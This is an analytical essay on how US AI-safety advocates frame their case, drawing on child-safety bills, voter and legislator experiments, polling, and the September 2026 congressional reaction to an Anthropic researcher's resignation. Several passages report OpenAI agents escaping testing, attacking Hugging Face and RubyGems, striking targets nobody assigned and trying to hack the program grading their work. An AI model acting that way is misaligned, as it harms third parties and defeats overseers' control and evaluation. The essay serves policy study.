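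Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a little more guarded. At its launch, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) listed three concerns in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*: current harms such as biased algorithms, national security, and "emerging risks", which they described only as threats that might evolve unpredictably. ARI has since become more direct. In July 2026 it endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act as a way to keep humans in control of advanced AI (MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Its founder's 2023 assurance that he was paying for everything is also out of date, since Open Philanthropy now publicly lists a $3 million grant to ARI among its grants on AI risk (*Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*).

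ARI's president, former congressman Brad Carson, cited harm to children and did not mention catastrophe when he testified to Cruz's committee in March 2026. *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026) compares preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Carson argues that Congress protected an industry it didn't yet understand, and that families whose children were preyed on online later found they couldn't sue. He warns that preemption without federal rules would do the same for AI and would be just as hard to undo.

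The hearing was about Section 230, so a speech on extinction would have been out of place. But Carson's requests went well beyond protecting children. He asked for independent audits and for compulsory insurance that would cost more for more capable systems. Both could apply to a company training a superintelligence, so this is a rare case of an advocate leading with injured families and asking for something that might also help prevent loss of control over AI.

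Common Sense Media talks about children, families and trust in AI. It came closest to arguing from catastrophic risk when it signed a letter supporting SB 53 that mentioned such risk in passing. It has campaigned on children and media for more than twenty years, so there is no reason to suspect a hidden motive.

### From the hearing to the GUARD Act

Hawley chaired the September 2025 hearing at which Adam Raine's father testified that ChatGPT had gone from helping his son with homework to coaching him towards suicide. Megan Garcia described the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Six weeks later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act.

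By May 2026 the bill had twenty sponsors, seven Republicans and thirteen Democrats, according to the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). The sponsors included Blackburn and Tom Cotton on the right and Chris Murphy on the left. The Judiciary Committee's vote was 22 to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. So far the issue has hardly divided the parties. But the AI Kill Switch Act, which addresses loss of control, also has sponsors from both parties, so bipartisan support isn't unique to children's bills.

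The GUARD Act was still waiting for a vote in the full Senate in late June. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), although IAPP had predicted that Blackburn's quarrel with Cruz would hold it back. By then the House had passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Both chambers supported protecting children, but they disagreed about how strict to be with companies.

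Leading with harm to children can also hurt advocates' credibility. They may avoid the charge of science fiction but be accused of moral panic instead. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns against "moral panic". ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the bill would in effect keep children off chatbots entirely. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that companies would have to check the age of adults too.

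Stories of children's deaths don't always overcome objections about a bill's costs or side effects. In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, and named three teenagers who had died, including Setzer and Raine (Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*). Newsom vetoed it that October because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots, and signed a milder chatbot bill the same day. He had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier. On both subjects, he rejected the strict bill and accepted a milder one.

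Technology companies are also helping to write these bills. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they are trying to get states to word their rules so that some key products are exempt.

### What the GUARD Act would ask of a superintelligence developer

The GUARD Act regulates chatbots that are publicly available to consumers, according to the law firm Covington (2026). If a company were training a system that it expected to outperform people at everything, most of the act's provisions would not apply until the company released the system to the public.

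| Provision | Before release | After public release |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | No duty | Verify every user's age |
| Ban on AI companions for minors | No duty | Keep minors away from companion chatbots |
| Disclosure | No duty | Tell users that the chatbot is not human and has no professional credentials |
| Penalties for sexual conduct with minors, or for urging them to self-harm or violence | No direct duty, but a reason to test for this behaviour | Don't offer a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly ignoring, the danger |

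Only the penalties might change what the company does beforehand. A company that never tested its chatbot for encouraging suicide could look reckless in court, so its lawyers would want tests and records. These tests wouldn't show whether the system could hack its way out of a data centre or deceive its developers. The company could also pass them by adding a filter that blocks conversations about self-harm, without changing the underlying system.

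If the company kept the system to itself and used it to design a more powerful successor, none of the four provisions would apply. The act also wouldn't have covered the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026, because they were still in testing.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the bill to protect children, so none of this is a fault in it, but it is a problem for an advocate who fears extinction and is thinking of spending a year on the bill. Even a law on frontier AI can require little. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with SB 53 while announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature had passed it, because it prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

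### Did the child-safety campaigns help frontier laws?

Advocates can reply that a narrow bill is worth fighting for because it brings allies, teaches them how to pass laws, and gets legislators used to regulating AI. There is good evidence that it brings allies. In September 2025, 23 organisations, most of them concerned with children or young people, wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53 (Encode (2025)). Sixteen of them had signed at least one of the June letters against the federal ban. They argued that policymakers had failed to foresee the harms of social media and that SB 53 would keep them from being caught off guard again, which is a reason to support a frontier law that doesn't depend on believing in extinction risk.

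It's less clear that the fight over preemption won them over. Common Sense Media had backed SB 53 since March 2025, three months before the letters (Common Sense Media (2025)), and a parents' group had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024. Encode took part in both campaigns and probably brought many of the same groups into each.

Encode says that after losing the audits in SB 53, it lobbied to restore them in Illinois, where SB 315 now requires them. This suggests that its skill came from losing an argument over a frontier bill, and a campaign about chatbots might not have taught it the same thing. But the June campaign did protect the states' freedom to pass such laws, which California, New York and Illinois have all since used. This is the largest benefit that people worried about extinction have had from an argument about children.

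The pattern is mixed among legislators. Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023, two years before the GUARD Act, so child safety didn't lead him to regulating advanced AI. Adam Schiff fits the pattern better. He was the lead Democrat on a children's chatbot bill in June 2026 (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)) and later proposed a frontier-AI bill, though nothing shows that one led to the other. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, signed the second June letter and in 2026 sponsored HB 286, a state bill that would require frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection.

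In March 2026, Blackburn released a draft federal framework that would place a duty of care on AI developers, which she lists as a child-protection measure (Senator Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Carson praised the draft. Its full title also includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so Blackburn may help override some of the state AI laws that she did more than any other senator to save in 2025.

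## What experiments on voters and legislators show

Campaigners who change their argument usually change other things too, but experimenters can vary the argument alone by assigning messages at random. The largest experiment of this kind on AI tested the distraction objection, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Nobody appears to have run the ideal experiment, which would make the same request of every legislator but warn some about extinction and others about present harms, then compare what they did.

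### The distraction objection

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar complaint from a House of Lords committee. Although the committee didn't rule out a catastrophe, it thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

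*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the objection as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. The paper questions both premises. It offers ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for the investment, since ChatGPT both excited investors and alarmed people who worry about extinction. But it accepts that extinction talk could distract somewhat if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms.

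### A test on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, recruiting participants through the survey platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

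One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

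The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection held for individuals, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
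| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Only the first increase, of 0.18, clearly survived the adjustment.

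The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact is the only result that supports the objection, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the adjustment. The third study, which was meant partly to check such findings, did not reproduce it. Based on that study's figures, any true fall among its participants was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. However, half of the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so there could still be a real effect in Britain.

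Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people are likely to consider the end of humanity no worse than misinformation, so some participants may not have taken the existential statements literally.

### What the ratings can't show

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* said the paper showed that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

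Her caution is justified, because a participant can rate both extinction and deepfakes a nine, but a committee with one free afternoon can't hold a full hearing on each, and an editor with space for one AI story can't run two. The experiment compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing, whereas in a newspaper the extinction story might have replaced one about deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

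California's lawmakers passed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks in the same year as SB 1047. But California has one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, and distraction would be more likely in a legislature that meets for only a month a year.

The experiment also measured the effect of reading five headlines once. Months of news coverage could have a larger effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop noticing them.

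### Emails to state legislators

The closest experiment on lawmakers dates from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe it in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 US state legislators, each of whom received one of six messages chosen at random.

Some of the emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. Each email also focused on either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar on AI, and Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on a link, registered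 or attended.

The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. It treats the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 134 would have engaged with a story. The theme made no difference in either party.

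No email was about extinction or loss of control. The Williams story is a good example of concrete-harms framing, but the alternative framing was competition with China, so the experiment tests only one of the two arguments AI safety advocates choose between. Facts did about as well as stories, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates who have no victim to point to. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, which suggests that being new to the subject didn't discourage them.

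Evidence from addiction policy favours personal stories more strongly. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials in which researchers emailed federal and state policymakers about addiction and recovery. Each trial used between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The policymakers had already championed the issue, so a story may work better on them than on a legislator who has never thought about AI.

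A click on an email also doesn't show how a legislator will vote. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four field experiments in two state legislatures and found that lobbying had no effect. Advocates can therefore use the email experiment to learn how to get a meeting, but it provides little evidence about how the legislator's position will change afterwards.

### Which messages people find most compelling

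Advocates have tested messages on the public more directly. Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that messages about existential risk did worst, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling.

Of the six topics, jobs came first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did poorly. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

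This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. It can't show whether a message about extinction would raise or lower support for a law. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried. Short messages also suit dangers that people already understand. An argument about superintelligence takes longer to explain, and García Martínez spends 45 minutes presenting it to her listeners.

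Jobs ranked first among the themes. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that chose jobs because of the ranking could therefore find that people agree with it but do nothing.

### When the warning comes from a chief executive

A small study from summer 2026 is more useful on messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

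In the first round, in late July, the script supported its warning about catastrophic risk by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced these citations with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped during testing and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the attack, and many were horrified. They had seen the catastrophic risks as conjecture in the first round but now took them seriously.

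This weakens the case for copying ControlAI's British briefings in America, at least with conservatives, because the briefings open with a list of signatories that includes Altman and Amodei. But the list also includes scientists, whom Engagious didn't test separately. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI scientists depend less on politics than their views of climate scientists do, which may make scientists safer messengers in that respect. But it also found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, largely because they worry about unintended consequences.

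Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, and only then raising the possibility that AI could threaten humanity by itself. An advocate who follows this order can still be open about her fear of extinction. She uses present harms to get attention and a real incident to make the larger danger believable.

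The findings come from a few focus groups, and Engagious changed the script as well as the messenger between rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. The firm can't say how much each change contributed. In the first round, participants supported all six of the firm's proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is generally true, advocates may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win support for a rule.

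Engagious tested an opposing script, which most message tests leave out. The script promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of these claims. But the opponents of SB 1047 mostly talked about compliance costs, open models and companies leaving California, which are harder to dismiss than promises of enormous gains.

### How the choices on offer change the answer

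Pollsters can greatly change support for a policy by changing what they compare it with, as AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June 2026 and paired many of the policies it asked about with an alternative.

When voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. When voters were asked only whether they supported national-security testing of the most capable models, 59% said yes. Both results favour regulation, but an advocate could use the first to tell a legislator that the public supports oversight by about ten to one, or the second to say less than three to one. The "no regulation" option made users responsible for all illegal activity, and few real opponents would describe their position that way.

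The answers on prohibition varied much more. In the survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. When voters chose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. The 82% were responding to a statement about smarter-than-human AI, which many people may not equate with a system slightly better than today's. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Still, an advocate for a superintelligence ban who quotes only the 82% omits that most of these voters preferred mandatory standards to the temporary ban. These results are also a reason for caution about ControlAI's British polls.

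The most common objection to regulation in Washington is that China will get ahead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) presented this trade-off to 1,741 registered voters, and they still preferred regulation. But respondents heard the objection only once, in a pollster's words, rather than for months in advertisements.

### Worry without votes

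Polls about AI measure at least three different things: whether people are worried, whether they care more about AI than about other issues, and whether they support a particular rule. Advocates often treat a high number on one as evidence of the others.

The most recent large poll on worry about AI comes from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

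Fewer people expect extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed around the start of June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Vaguer wording produces much higher figures. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a poll in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity, which could include harms short of extinction.

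The Argument also asked about priorities, and only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, so about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (two in 27) did put it there. That is barely higher than the 6% among voters in general.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority". Lawmakers can learn little from this agreement alone, because people readily call something a priority when they don't have to rank it against other issues. Convincing voters of the danger may therefore not be enough to make politicians act.

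A legislator who sees these numbers might reasonably conclude that voting for an AI safety bill is safe because most people would approve, and that voting against it is nearly as safe because few people would base their vote on it. A disaster could quickly make voting against it riskier. The Argument's pollster, Lakshya Jain, compared AI to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how much the decision would hurt Republicans.

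### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The parties differ less over AI than over most issues, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, and the parties agreed far more on this than on other issues. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that a majority of every political group thought the government had done too little. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), voters split evenly on working with other countries.

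| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | The Brighter Side |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
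| Government should control AI exports to adversaries | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| America should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than 20 points on whether AI is moving too fast or needs more regulation, but five points or less on keeping AI under human control. Differences between pollsters explain part of this, and the parties can't be very far apart when more than 80% of people agree with a statement. But in a single AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about the speed of AI while giving similar importance to human control.

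Among voters, concern about losing control of AI doesn't seem to be partisan. This supports CSIS's prediction that the parties can agree on guarding against the worst outcomes more easily than on some other AI issues. But AP-NORC found just as much agreement on the far more ordinary concern of protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that environmental harm mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with China mattered more to Republicans. An advocate who wants support from both parties should therefore be cautious about leading with data centres' effect on the climate, even though the harm is concrete.

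People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what advocates ask legislators to do. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted America to act alone. This split is a problem for ControlAI and the other groups that want an international ban. Support also depends on the exact proposal. Engagious found that most of the conservative men who worried about China ignoring the rules supported a binding international agreement.

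Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Opinions about regulators may depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that, a year into Trump's second term, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

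### How AI bills become partisan

Lawmakers may disagree even when voters agree, since they have to choose a particular rule while lobbyists and party leaders watch. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and did case studies of AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Fewer than 2% of the legislators they contacted took part in the survey, so the case studies are probably the better evidence.

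Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which framing affects; the kind of rule they propose; who campaigns for it; and which existing area of policy the issue falls into. Early AI bills often won support from both parties because their backers relied on academics whom both parties trusted, proposed flexible rules, and kept AI away from subjects that already divided the parties. Jacobson and colleagues call this last tactic "subsystem shopping". For instance, a bill about an algorithm that sets insurance prices could be a matter of insurance law or of racial discrimination, and legislators might vote differently depending on which they thought it was.

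This gives extinction risk one advantage over some present harms. Republicans and Democrats had no established positions on superintelligence, but they had been arguing about discrimination and policing for decades. Ted Cruz's attack on the phrase "algorithmic discrimination" is the kind of reaction Jacobson and colleagues would expect. Child safety has a similar advantage, since both parties want to be seen protecting children.

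The advantage may not last once a bill imposes serious duties. Jacobson and colleagues found that cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. SB 1047 likewise lost votes in California's Senate as the industry's campaign against it grew.

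## The September 2026 extinction warnings in Congress

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and that AI developers themselves sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Advocates had spent three years making this argument to congressional offices in individual meetings. That week, most of Congress heard it, and dozens of members responded publicly.

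### Five days of warnings

Coxon was not a senior figure and had not been at Anthropic long. Solender says he had been there four months, while Stauffer (2026) says six weeks in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, written for the conservative site Legal Insurrection. His post still drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

His colleagues then agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, though he thought existing models posed little risk. He also said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board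 that Wednesday, expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if companies built it without better alignment.

None of these estimates was unusual among AI researchers. Axios points out that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but hardly anyone outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He described those agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had given it and tried to hack the program grading its work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable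 swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, which would require the government's help. Finally, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from the weak models of that time.

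### What members asked for

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, counted two governors, seven senators and thirteen representatives who soon responded to Coxon's post by calling for AI regulation. Only three of the 22 were Republicans: Anna Paulina Luna, Nathaniel Moran and Ted Cruz. Solender, who counted more broadly, also found mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans.

The lawmakers agreed more on the urgency than on a remedy. Luna wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill that he and Moran had introduced in July. Moran, however, said that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised a bill to ban superintelligence.

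The most surprising response came from Cruz, who had spent the previous two years attacking AI safety groups and trying to block state AI laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Semafor's sources said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. If they were right, an open warning of extinction helped persuade one of the senators least sympathetic to AI safety advocates. But the sources were anonymous, and the bill they expected within about a week was not on Transformer's December list of serious frontier-AI bills before Congress.

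Sanders also arranged a closed briefing for senators of both parties. According to LaCasse, he planned to bring in Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. ControlAI's advisers could only show lawmakers a list of eminent people who were worried, but Sanders could have one of them speak to senators alongside someone who had examined the evidence.

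### Why Congress listened this time

Coxon's message was nearly the same as the one Malo Bourgon of MIRI gave senators in writing in 2023, which most of them did not act on at the time. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote on 13 September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that he had been "hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years". The new developments he cited were that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that the technology was advancing faster than expected.

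Earlier warnings had come from MIRI, a small nonprofit whose existence depended on the danger being real, and from the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement, who had products to sell. The new warnings came from Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity when he left, and Hubinger, who still worked there and spoke against the company's commercial interest in sounding safe. A lawmaker who couldn't judge the technical argument could still see that these people were taking a risk by making it.

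Congress had also started to act before Coxon resigned. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill on 23 July, nearly seven weeks earlier, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links it to the Hugging Face attack. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. More incidents came to light during the week of the warnings. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Without these attacks, a sceptical member could have dismissed Coxon's warning as a young man's theory.

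Activists had prepared the public too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some people in AI safety were trying to convince a mass audience that superintelligence could end civilisation. They sponsored social media posts and worked with influencers, including the YouTube presenter Hank Green. One of these activists, Jeffrey Ladish, appeared with Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI, and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. The history of Sanders's ban therefore began well before Coxon's post.

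These campaigners also used arguments that weren't about extinction. Creators on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job automation. On the right, a group called Humans First argued for regulation as a pro-family cause that suited Trump's supporters. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the group's origins to effective altruists, but quotes a campaigner who says she joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children.

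The blunt wording probably helped the post spread. Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, much as Nate Soares complains about advocates. A post about inadequate incident reporting probably wouldn't have drawn 110 million views. But the same wording had left Congress mostly unmoved when it came from an outsider, before any AI system had attacked a company. Soares's supporters can fairly claim that candour made the warning more effective in these circumstances, but the episode doesn't show that candour would have worked without them.

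The established advocacy groups changed their language that month. On 16 September, a coalition told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026) that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included Encode and Common Sense Media, whose joint letter of June 2025 against the ban on state AI laws had not mentioned catastrophe. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They mentioned chatbot rules for children only near the end, among other measures they said deserved attention.

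These groups could now raise existential risk near the top of a letter to the Senate. They justified doing so by citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, so they too were responding to events.

### "Usually undermines their credibility"

The ranking Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, reacted as critics of extinction-risk framing would predict. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that anyone who arrived with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility".

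This is the clearest statement any legislator has made that these warnings can damage the credibility of the people who give them, and advocates should take it seriously. The word "usually" implies that the lawmaker had met others who made similar predictions and had trusted them less for it. Other lawmakers may well agree, since most wouldn't tell an advocate this directly and even this one would say it only anonymously.

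But the same lawmaker thought Congress needed "a better handle" on AI and supported a select committee, partly because it would spare their own staff from having to learn the subject. Coxon lost this lawmaker's trust but kept their support for a modest request. He might have lost more if he had asked them to sponsor a ban.

The Daily Wire's more substantive complaint is that Coxon never explained how AI could get from hacking one website to killing everyone. It argues that an AI couldn't simply hack many critical systems, such as those running nuclear plants, because they have no connection to the internet. García Martínez raised the same objection when he asked "How so?" Amodei's botnet scenario partly answers it by describing how a swarm could do enormous damage and how soon, but the scenario is a catastrophe, not extinction. An advocate who uses the Hugging Face attack to prove that humanity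 could die out still has to explain most of the steps from one to the other.

### A plot by the companies?

Many people who distrusted the warnings thought they served the companies' interests. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI should be straightforward because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". But the industry's enthusiasm for regulation made critics on the left and the right suspicious.

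Wimbish and Dayen, in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, called the reaction in Congress "mass panic". They argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending so quickly that they might want a slowdown for financial reasons, and that letting the largest companies agree on a pace would create a cartel. They wanted the government to use existing laws instead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026) was willing to suppose in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worry was genuine, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

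Others on the left repeated the distraction objection. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* called it bizarre that one industry could describe its product as essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate everyone. The site's editor, Josh Marshall, noted that effective altruists and people with similar philosophies were everywhere among both AI developers and those raising the alarm.

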